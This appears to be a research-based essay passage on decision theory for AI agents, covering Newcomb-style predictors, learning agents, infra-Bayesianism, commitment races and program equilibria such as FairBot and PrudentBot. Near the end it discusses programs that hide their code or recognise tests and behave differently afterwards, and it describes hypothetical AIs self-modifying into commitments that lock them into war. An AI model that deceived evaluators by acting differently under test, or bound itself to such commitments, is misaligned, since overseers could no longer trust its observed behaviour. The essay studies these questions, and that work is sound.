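*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models the range between a useless predictor and a perfect one. If the player one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

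p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1, this equals p, so the forecast follows the policy exactly. At α = 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever the player does. With the paper's payoffs, one-boxing is best when accuracy is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best below that. Neal calculated the same threshold for a prize ten times the side payment.

No single threshold of this kind works for ASP, because the predictor's accuracy depends on how the player thinks. The same program may predict quick players perfectly but predict two-boxing for any player whose reasoning it can't analyze, which makes it no better than "return DEFECT" for those players. A more useful test is whether the player could change the forecast by choosing in a different way. A player that can commit to one-boxing early can change the ASP predictor's forecast, whereas no player can change the output of "return DEFECT".

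Kosoy later sketched a model in which a player can make itself predictable by not running programs that need more computation than the predictor can manage. If the player avoids these programs, the predictor simulates it successfully. Otherwise, the predictor may simply expect defection. How long the player thinks becomes part of its behaviour, and a payoff that depends on behaviour can be fair. Leong similarly treated some rewards for a procedure's inner workings as fair in a draft.

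Some predictors are still hard to classify. Imagine one that can follow only the first ten steps of a player's reasoning and fills the box if the player has settled on one-boxing by then. It responds to how the player chooses, but it may reward only players that take one box almost by reflex. A player that decided everything in ten steps would do badly at most other problems. A theory deserves blame for losing to this predictor only if another theory could beat it without losing more elsewhere. Dai thought this was possible for ASP, but Leong doubted it.

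## Can an agent learn from experience to settle?

A designer who can't work out when a player should stop thinking could let the player learn this by practice. A player that meets predictors repeatedly can see which ways of choosing earn money and keep to those. Schmidt-Petri argued that repetition changes the problem, because the player can now take one box today to improve what it finds in the box tomorrow. But a program may face thousands of similar choices, and then the repeated problem may be the one that matters.

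### What does trial and error teach?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more. The simplest "value-based" learners keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners came to choose the actions with the highest expected utility, as one would expect of programs that maximise average reward.

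In Newcomb's problem, the action that earns more on average depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it forecasts each of the learner's acts with 99% accuracy, including experiments, one-boxing earns far more on average than two-boxing, as in the evidential calculation. The learner therefore comes to take one box.

If the predictor knows only how often the learner takes each option, a learner that one-boxes 95% of the time finds the box full in 95% of rounds, whether or not it is experimenting. One-boxing averages $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing, and the box is full less often. Once it two-boxes 95% of the time, one-boxing averages $50,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Two-boxing still looks better, although the learner now earns about $900,000 less per round than it did at the start. The logical inductor player that always took the 10 failed in much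 the same way.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that when an environment responds to a learner's policy, a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best to a learner that follows it. One-boxing fails this test if the predictor knows only the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it, and so never settles on any policy.

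In Death in Damascus, for example, if Death knows the man's probabilities but not how his coin will land, the ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that keeps moving to whichever city has lately been safer makes Death more likely to go there too, and may swing back and forth indefinitely.

These learners look only at what each action has paid. A learner that also models how its choices affect later forecasts might do better.

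### How patient must the learner be?

In 2019, Abram Demski asked Vanessa Kosoy how the learning agents she was studying would fare if they repeatedly met a much slower predictor. He worried that they would settle on two-boxing or never settle on either choice. An agent that was two-boxing would favor a model in which one-boxing fills the box, and so would switch to one-boxing. It would then favor a model in which its choice has no effect on the box, so that taking both pays more.

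Kosoy answered that the result depends on whether the predictor learns from the agent's choices. If it does, a patient agent converges to one-boxing. The predictor is simple enough for the agent to include a full description of it among its hypotheses, so the agent can learn that the predictor will fill the box after the agent one-boxes for long enough. If the predictor examines only the agent's source code, the agent converges to two-boxing.

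How much patience this takes depends on the amounts in the boxes and the time between meetings. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed last time. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 at the next meeting. If a dollar at the next meeting is worth γ dollars now, one-boxing is better as long as γ is above 0.001. An agent that values money 5% less for each year of delay does better by two-boxing only if the meetings are more than about 135 years apart. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead of $1,000, that threshold would fall to about 14 years.

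Demski was interested in agents impatient enough to fall below this threshold. Such an agent takes both boxes in every round, but it would rather have been an agent that predictably takes one, and it would commit itself to one-boxing in the next round if it could. Kosoy saw nothing wrong with its choice, because an agent that cares so little about the future should give up later gains for immediate ones. If the agent could commit itself in a way the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and secure a full box for the next round.

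Demski replied that this makes the agent inconsistent over time, like a person who would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but $100 today over $110 tomorrow. He found it somewhat plausible that the problem comes from how the agent discounts the future, but offered a case in which discounting can't be the cause. In this case, the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, with access to each other's source code. The predictor is a logical inductor that has learned from similar problems, so its first forecast is likely to be right. An agent that predictably one-boxes then gets the million in the first round, and even a very impatient agent would prefer that to $1,000.

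The same difficulty arises when an agent expects never to meet a predictor again. With no later rounds to influence, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. If both sides know which round will be the last, one-boxing in the second-to-last round can't improve the last one, so the agent has no reason to one-box then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

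Kosoy held that an impatient two-boxer does better by its own standards than an agent that one-boxes in any round. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, because nothing the agent does can affect that guess. For a predictor that is right the first time, the argument depended on whether a much stronger agent would defy the forecast, and Demski thought such an agent had no reason to.

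Kosoy then asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets its first forecast right. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. But then, she argued, it would also learn that one-boxing leads predictors to fill the box.

This is her best reply, because an agent with no relevant experience has little reason to trust a predictor it has just met. The reply may also help with the last meeting. If the agent has met many predictors once each, and its choice always matched the forecast, that lesson applies to the last one too. But if it has learned only that predictors respond to its past choices, it has nothing to gain by one-boxing when no more meetings will follow.

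### Can it learn when to stop thinking?

Demski suggested that an agent could get the experience it needs by practising mentally. The agent is given the source code of the whole problem, including the predictor and itself, and a fixed amount of time to think. It spends the first part of that time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind, considering each one separately and trying only to get the best score on it. It can then learn that deciding early helps when it faces a predictor.

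The agent never has to give up a reward now for one later, so impatience is not an obstacle here. Timing is still an obstacle, because the agent may discover the value of deciding early only after the predictor has stopped following its reasoning. Demski thought that two-boxing would then probably be the best the agent could do.

Kosoy found the idea reasonable, and her model of a player that stays predictable by avoiding expensive programs was a way to carry it out. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a predictor, and it has a computer on which it can run any program it likes. Each round goes as follows:

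1. The predictor sees the agent's complete internal state at the start of the round, including any random bits the agent will use.
2. It tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too expensive for the predictor to run.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the predictor copies the move it foresees. If the simulation fails, the predictor defects.

The agent's hypotheses can be incomplete, meaning they describe some regularity in the world and leave the rest open. The agent favors the hypothesis that guarantees it the highest payoff, and keeps to it as long as experience confirms it. The table compares two hypotheses the agent could learn, using the payoffs from Lewis's version of the dilemma.

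| What the agent might learn | Payoff this guarantees |
|---|---|
| "If I run no expensive programs and cooperate, the predictor cooperates" | $1,000,000 |
| An exact rule that gives the predictor's move for every state the agent could be in | $1,000 |

An agent that knows the exact rule can compute the forecast. That ability hurt the player in ASP, but it does no harm here. The rule doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, and the predictor defects in some states, so the rule alone guarantees only the $1,000 for mutual defection. The less detailed hypothesis guarantees the matched outcome, so the agent converges to cooperation.

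Kosoy assumes that the agent can't exploit the predictor, since otherwise it could get more than $1,000,000. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the predictor does when its simulation fails. If the predictor cooperated in that case, the agent could run a program that takes too much computation to simulate, defect, and collect $1,001,000 every round. The agent learns to settle for $1,000,000 because this predictor treats any agent it can't simulate as a defector.

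The sketch also requires the agent to consider that running a program might have side effects, even if the agent ignores the output. In most learning models, thinking affects the world only through the action it leads to. An agent built on that assumption could never learn that its calculations were costing it the million.

### How does planning for the worst lead to one-boxing?

Kosoy's sketch draws on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she developed with a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, and the usual guarantees of good performance require the true description to be among them. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that predictors break this condition, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating it.

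A learner with the wrong hypotheses can fail to learn even the parts of the world it could have understood. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern the learner has considered. The learner's mistakes about the odd bits can stop it from learning the pattern in the even ones.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even bits while leaving the odd ones unspecified. It is a *set* of probability distributions, containing every distribution that fits the pattern. The agent evaluates each policy by its expected payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result. Researchers in this field call whatever selects the worst case "Murphy".

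On its own, this rule still favours two-boxing, as it did for Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, change the result with what they call the "Nirvana trick". Each environment in the set comes with a fixed forecast of the agent's policy. If the agent ever does something that contradicts the forecast, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* works through Newcomb's problem in this way with smaller sums. With the usual prizes, the payoffs are:

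| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| **Takes both** | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment in which the forecast is wrong, because that would give the agent an infinite reward. Only the two cells in which the forecast is right remain, and of those the agent prefers the one with the million. Although the trick makes fooling the predictor worth infinitely more than settling, the agent doesn't try it, because it plans for the worst case and the infinite reward ensures that the predictor is never fooled in the worst case.

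Diffractor later reported that the infinite reward, though it looks artificial, "pops straight out" of a more elegant version of the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version of this kind. When the agent's act contradicts the forecast, the model treats the situation as logically impossible and the history stops. The probability that would have gone to that history disappears, along with the loss the agent would have suffered there. Murphy tries to make the agent's losses as large as possible, so it again has no reason to choose a wrong forecast.

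The infinite version fails if the agent can act at random. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between one box and two, it has a 50% chance of making the choice the predictor didn't expect, so even the worst case is infinitely good. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore require the agent's policy to be deterministic. The agent can still use a coin, but the coin counts as part of the environment, and the agent can't assume that the coin is fair or unpredictable.

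One reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the infra-Bayesian approach is just EDT with a probability of zero for wrong forecasts. According to the reply, the two do agree exactly in Newcomb's problem. They differ in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent that has seen the coin land against it refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, as UDT recommends, because it still takes into account what its policy would have earned had the coin landed the other way.

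### What does the agent have to know already?

So far this shows only what the agent does if it accepts the right hypothesis. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also considers an agent that meets the same predictor many times. The agent's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy would have. If the hypothesis described above is among those the agent considers, it can keep its regret low only by converging to one-boxing. Someone still has to give the agent a class of hypotheses that includes predictors of its policy, but this is a weaker requirement than giving it a complete model of the predictor.

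The method has a problem when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is perfect and puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box *on seeing a full box*. Suppose also that the agent would take one box if it saw the million and both if it didn't, like the cooperative responder that Viger and colleagues describe. Murphy can choose an environment in which the predictor wrongly predicts that this agent will take both boxes when it sees the million. The box is then empty, so the agent can't prove the prediction wrong and never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, so the theory gives it no reason to prefer the policy that would earn the million.

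This problem violates a general condition called pseudocausality, which requires, roughly, that the environment not punish a policy for what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* treats this condition as the theory's own standard of fairness.

A small amount of error solves the problem. Suppose the predictor has a 1% chance each round of filling the box by mistake when it expects the agent to take both. Eventually the agent will see a full box, take only that one, and contradict the forecast. The chance that Murphy's environment avoids a contradiction falls to about 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Over enough rounds, the agent's best policy is to take one box whenever it sees the million. This kind of learner can therefore settle more easily with a predictor that occasionally errs than with a perfect one.

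### A working program

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented the first working program of this kind for simple decision problems. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
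| **Takes one box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Takes both** | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and the predictor reads that probability directly. The chance that it forecasts one-boxing is again p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy. The agent gets 10 times that probability from the opaque box, on average, and 1 − p from the transparent one. Its expected payoff is therefore

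10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

Always one-boxing (p = 1) yields 10α, and always two-boxing (p = 0) yields 11 − 10α. The threshold for these payoffs is α = 0.55, where the two are equal. The payoff rises steadily with p when the accuracy α is above 0.55 and falls when it is below, so acting at random never helps. At exactly 0.55, every policy yields 5.5.

| Accuracy α | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
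|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The program calculated the worst-case expected payoff for a range of values of p and used the value with the highest. Over 1,000 simulated rounds at each accuracy level, it consistently chose the best policy and earned the payoff that the formula predicts.

But the agent didn't learn to do this. The programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it didn't use the results of earlier rounds. In the paper's words, "there is nothing to be learned". With everything known, the worst case and the expected case are the same, so the agent only calculated which policy pays most on average. Any program that did the same calculation would have one-boxed at the same accuracies. The experiment confirms that the program works, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn from experience that a predictor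 is worth settling with.

Being told the predictor's accuracy makes a big difference. Suppose the agent knew only that it was somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and still planned for the worst. Always one-boxing would guarantee only 5, because the predictor might be guessing, and always two-boxing would guarantee only 1, because the predictor might be perfect. Taking one box half the time would guarantee 5.5, since by the formula the box is then full half the time at any accuracy. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore toss a fair coin, and against a perfect predictor it would earn 5.5 per round instead of the 10 it could get by always one-boxing. To do better, it would have to use its experience to narrow the range.

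The paper includes an experiment in which the agent learns, but without a predictor. The agent repeatedly picks one of two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually pays better also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Planning for the worst protects a learner whose beliefs are badly wrong, but it leads to more regret when the danger is rare.

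### Do two learners settle with each other?

When the predictor is another learner, each side has to learn about something that changes in response. Demski thought it reasonable to ask for a learning method that reaches a good joint outcome with others who use the same method, where "good" means that no other outcome would be better for everybody. Kosoy wasn't sure. She wanted to know what would count as "the same method", and whether an agent would have to do worse elsewhere to get this result.

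*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learning agent that might meet Demski's request. The agent faces a long series of choices and considers many hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. The agent's own estimates must also be no higher, on average, than the rewards it gets.

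One of their examples is a simple version of the choice between settling and fooling. A safe option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the safe option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could work out every consequence of its own program would contradict itself, because whichever option it expected to take, the other would pay more. A learner avoids this contradiction by testing hypotheses against experience. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is right every time it is tested, so the agent must come to expect at least 0.5. Since it can't go on expecting more than it earns, it must earn 0.5, which means taking the safe option almost every time. Any hypothesis that predicts 1 for the other option fails every test, because that option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

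The agent learns this while trying only to get the best reward in the current round. But the example is unusually favourable to settling, because the payoff depends on the agent's actual choice even when that choice is a test. A predictor that couldn't foresee the tests would sometimes pay out the larger sum, which would give the agent some evidence that fooling it works.

The results are less definite when two of these learners play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could secure on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes lasting cooperation, even though neither agent cares about later rounds. It also includes lasting defection, so two learners won't necessarily settle.

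*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that cooperate because they predict their own actions along with everything else. A standard learner treats its own choices as separate from the world it predicts. An agent that predicts both can notice that similar agents behave similarly, so its own choice is evidence of what they will do. It then reasons as EDT recommends and will cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a single prisoner's dilemma. These agents extend AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power.

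Unlike infra-Bayesian agents, these agents need the truth to be among their hypotheses, including the truth about themselves and about every other agent that is predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues show that an idealised agent can meet this condition by using a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Agents that meet the condition come to predict each other correctly, and their play converges to what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does approximately the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely its choices are connected with everyone else's. Two agents can be in such an equilibrium when both defect and each believes the other would defect whatever it did. As long as neither tries cooperating, neither has any evidence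 that this belief is wrong.

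## Does readiness to settle let others exploit the agent?

Newcomb's predictor wants nothing for itself, so a player who settles keeps the whole million. When the other party has its own aims, the two sides must also divide the gains, and the side more willing to give way may get very little.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a bargaining game, which Wei Dai thought lay behind ASP. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

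One player is a human. The other follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, her opponent will foresee this and write 1, because 0 would pay it nothing and anything above 1 would push the total over 10. She writes 9, it writes 1, and the better predictor goes home with $1. (She doesn't write 10, because her opponent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to let her have the money.)

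The table gives the payoffs for three of the numbers, with the human's first.

| | Opponent writes 1 | Opponent writes 5 | Opponent writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human writes 1** | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Human writes 5** | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| **Human writes 9** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Each of the eleven pairs of numbers that add up to 10 is an equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only their own number. Newcomb's problem has only one matched outcome, so a player who aims for it knows what to do. In this game, players who agree to predict each other correctly and waste nothing must still decide how to split the $10, and one could get $9 while the other gets $1.

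Greed is also much more tempting here than in Newcomb's problem, where a scheme for fooling the predictor had to work more than 99.9% of the time. A player who could be sure of $5 by asking for an even split gains on average by demanding $9 if the other side gives way more than about 56% of the time.

A predictor could make the demand unprofitable by sometimes refusing it. In a February 2026 AXRP interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist suggests responding to a lopsided offer by staying somewhat cooperative but punishing it enough that making it isn't worthwhile. Suppose the predictor writes 5 when it foresees a 5, but when it foresees a 9 it writes 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The human then averages only $4.50 by writing 9, so she would do better to write 5. But this deters only a human who knows about it. The human in the story acts on a general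 belief about good predictors, so refusing her half the time would cost the predictor 50 cents on average without changing what she writes.

### Why would anyone commit before thinking?

The human wins because she fixes her number first and her opponent adapts to it. If both players understand this, each wants to be the one who doesn't adapt. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the rush to commit that can follow. It concerns agents that consider only the consequences of their options, not how those options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, since the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, they crash.

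The order of moves in these races depends on what each side knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent is "second" if it already knows of the other's commitment when it chooses. It can therefore avoid being second by not finding out what the other side will do, so skill at prediction can be a handicap. Demski's method for ASP already risked choosing a policy too early, and having a rival makes that more likely.

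*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which both sides mean well. Two AIs think about game theory for a while, and then each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

The two standards can easily conflict. Nash's standard picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and B has no use for more than $5. Nash's standard gives them $5 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about $6.67 and B about $3.33, because the most A could gain is twice the most B could gain. If each has bound itself to the standard that favours it, their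 demands add up to about $11.67 and neither can back down.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents this capable, who might be expected to foresee the danger, may commit themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others do. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for software, which can bind itself by changing its own code and may find it easier to convince others that it has done so. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

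Attempts to solve it have had mixed results. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could avoid outside influence by committing itself before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The surviving claim is that the proposal would stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands, like the $1.67 above, from escalating into disaster.

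In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy said that commitments would have to expire after some finite time. Demski had "a little hope" for a version with no race and no arbitrary time limit, but he agreed that the prospects looked poor. Kosoy thought an agent might be able to choose the limit as it went along.

### Can a program cooperate without being easy prey?

An agent is harder to exploit if it cooperates only with those who cooperate with it. Gauthier's constrained maximizers tried to do this by reading other people's characters, and programs may be able to do it by reading each other's code.

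Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and presumably cares nothing for the other town's streets. This makes a prisoner's dilemma in which giving to the climate counts as cooperating:

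| | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to the climate** | 40,000 each | Fund 1: 20,000; Fund 2: 50,000 |
| **Fund 1 cleans its own streets** | Fund 1: 50,000; Fund 2: 20,000 | 30,000 each |

Now suppose each fund hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither fund could do better by submitting a different program. In the simplest cooperative pair, both funds submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Nobody can exploit this program, but it defects if the other fund's code has even one extra space. Real funds would probably need different code, since they support different causes.

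FairBot, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), checks what its opponent does rather than how it is written. It cooperates only if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

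It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out the argument that they succeed, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and suppose that PA has a proof of S.
2. Each FairBot is looking for a proof that the other cooperates. A proof of S would provide one, so both would cooperate.
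3. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can work this out from the two programs' code, without knowing whether a proof of S exists.
4. Löb's theorem says that if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
5. PA therefore proves S. Both FairBots find a proof, and both cooperate.

Step 4 is the surprising one because PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. This result, Löb's theorem, is also why Demski's player didn't cross the Troll Bridge.

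The argument does not depend on cooperation being the better result. A program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it can prove by the same five steps that both will defect, and so they do. Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, compared designing such programs to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, which needs to be a good one.

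Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this generous-sounding program is exploited by a FairBot with the same limit on the length of its proofs. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and its opponent would defect, which is impossible because FairBot cannot be exploited. So both fail, FairBot defects, and the generous-sounding program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this with the proof assistant Lean, settling a question that earlier researchers had left open.

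### Should it exploit those who cooperate with everyone?

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. That gives up 10,000 units for nothing in the funds' game, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
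- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that PA is consistent. Without this assumption, it couldn't prove even that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates.

The table shows what the program in each row earns in the funds' game, in thousands of units.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
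|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| **DefectBot** | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **FairBot** | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| **PrudentBot** | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never earns less than FairBot. It takes the larger payoff from a program that can't respond to being exploited, and it settles with programs that can.

Ideally, PrudentBot would check whether its opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, but it only checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot. Oesterheld calls this "hacky" in the interview. The test can miss exploitable opponents such as JustBot, a program that cooperates with anyone it can prove would cooperate with *FairBot*. A program that provably cooperates with FairBot could defect against JustBot, and JustBot would still cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot anyway, because JustBot passes both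 tests.

People disagree about how much CooperateBots matter. Barasz and colleagues point out that many things could count as one. A cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. Oesterheld thinks it depends on who wrote the opponent. In a tournament, he guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries fundamentally don't work, and it makes sense to exploit those. But a clever author might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a second program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, a fund that defects against CooperateBot averages at most 40,000 units, while one that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the second program averages 45,000.

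No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which would not. Somebody can always design an opponent that penalises a sensible feature, just as somebody can design a problem that targets a particular decision theory.

### Proofs or simulations?

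The programs described so far may search for proofs without limit, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and defect if it is too low to complete any proofs. The two programs don't need the same limit. But Levine lists the required size of the limit as an open problem, so nobody can yet say how much computation this kind of cooperation would take.

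A more basic worry is that people can rarely prove anything useful about complicated programs, especially neural networks. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent. It is less clear whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's "ε-grounded FairBot" has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet with ε at 1%, they run 99 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating further. Each program up the chain then copies that cooperation.

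This program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. DefectBot averages 30,200 units against it in the funds' game, far below the 40,000 a fund could get by cooperating. A larger ε makes the program faster but easier to exploit, and if ε exceeds one half, a fund would do better to submit DefectBot. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

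In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate in every pairing. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's original test. If ε is 1%, PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot 99% of the time. The result excludes the program that cooperates only with exact copies.

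Simulation becomes harder with three players. If every program simulates both of the others, each call starts two more, and the calls multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by passing the same list of random numbers to every simulation, so that they all stop at the same point. If the players also share one public list, they can sustain any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could impose on that player.

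Without a shared list of random numbers, a player can sometimes get away with cheating. Suppose Alice secretly defects with a small probability. Her two partners simulate her with different random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. If punishing her requires both of them, she may go unpunished.

### What if the other side can hide its code?

All these programs are designed on the assumption that the program they read is the one they will face. An opponent that looked cooperative and then defected would get the fooling outcome, like a player who deceived Newcomb's predictor. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. Their adapted FairBot cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program that it can prove would cooperate. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because its actual opponent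 may be a program that it can't prove would cooperate.

There is also a provable limit to what partial information can achieve. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program from outside doesn't help if the program can recognise the tests and behave differently afterwards. An agent can therefore safely be ready to settle only if it can tell a partner who will cooperate from one who won't.

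### Must good agents reach an efficient outcome?

Even when programs read each other perfectly, the result can be lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld notes, one program may cooperate 100% of the time while the other cooperates only 60% of the time and threatens to always defect if its partner doesn't accept this. In the funds' game, the full cooperator would average 32,000 units and its partner 44,000. The full cooperator accepts because mutual defection would give it only 30,000. Neither program has fooled the other, and both do better than under mutual defection, but one gets most of the benefit. Game theorists often welcome having so many possible outcomes. Oesterheld has mixed feelings, because "anything can happen", including very bad outcomes, and more possibilities make it harder for the players to coordinate on one.

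Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot don't solve this problem. In games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, these programs turn the question of whether to cooperate into a bargaining problem about how to cooperate, and they offer no way to resolve it.

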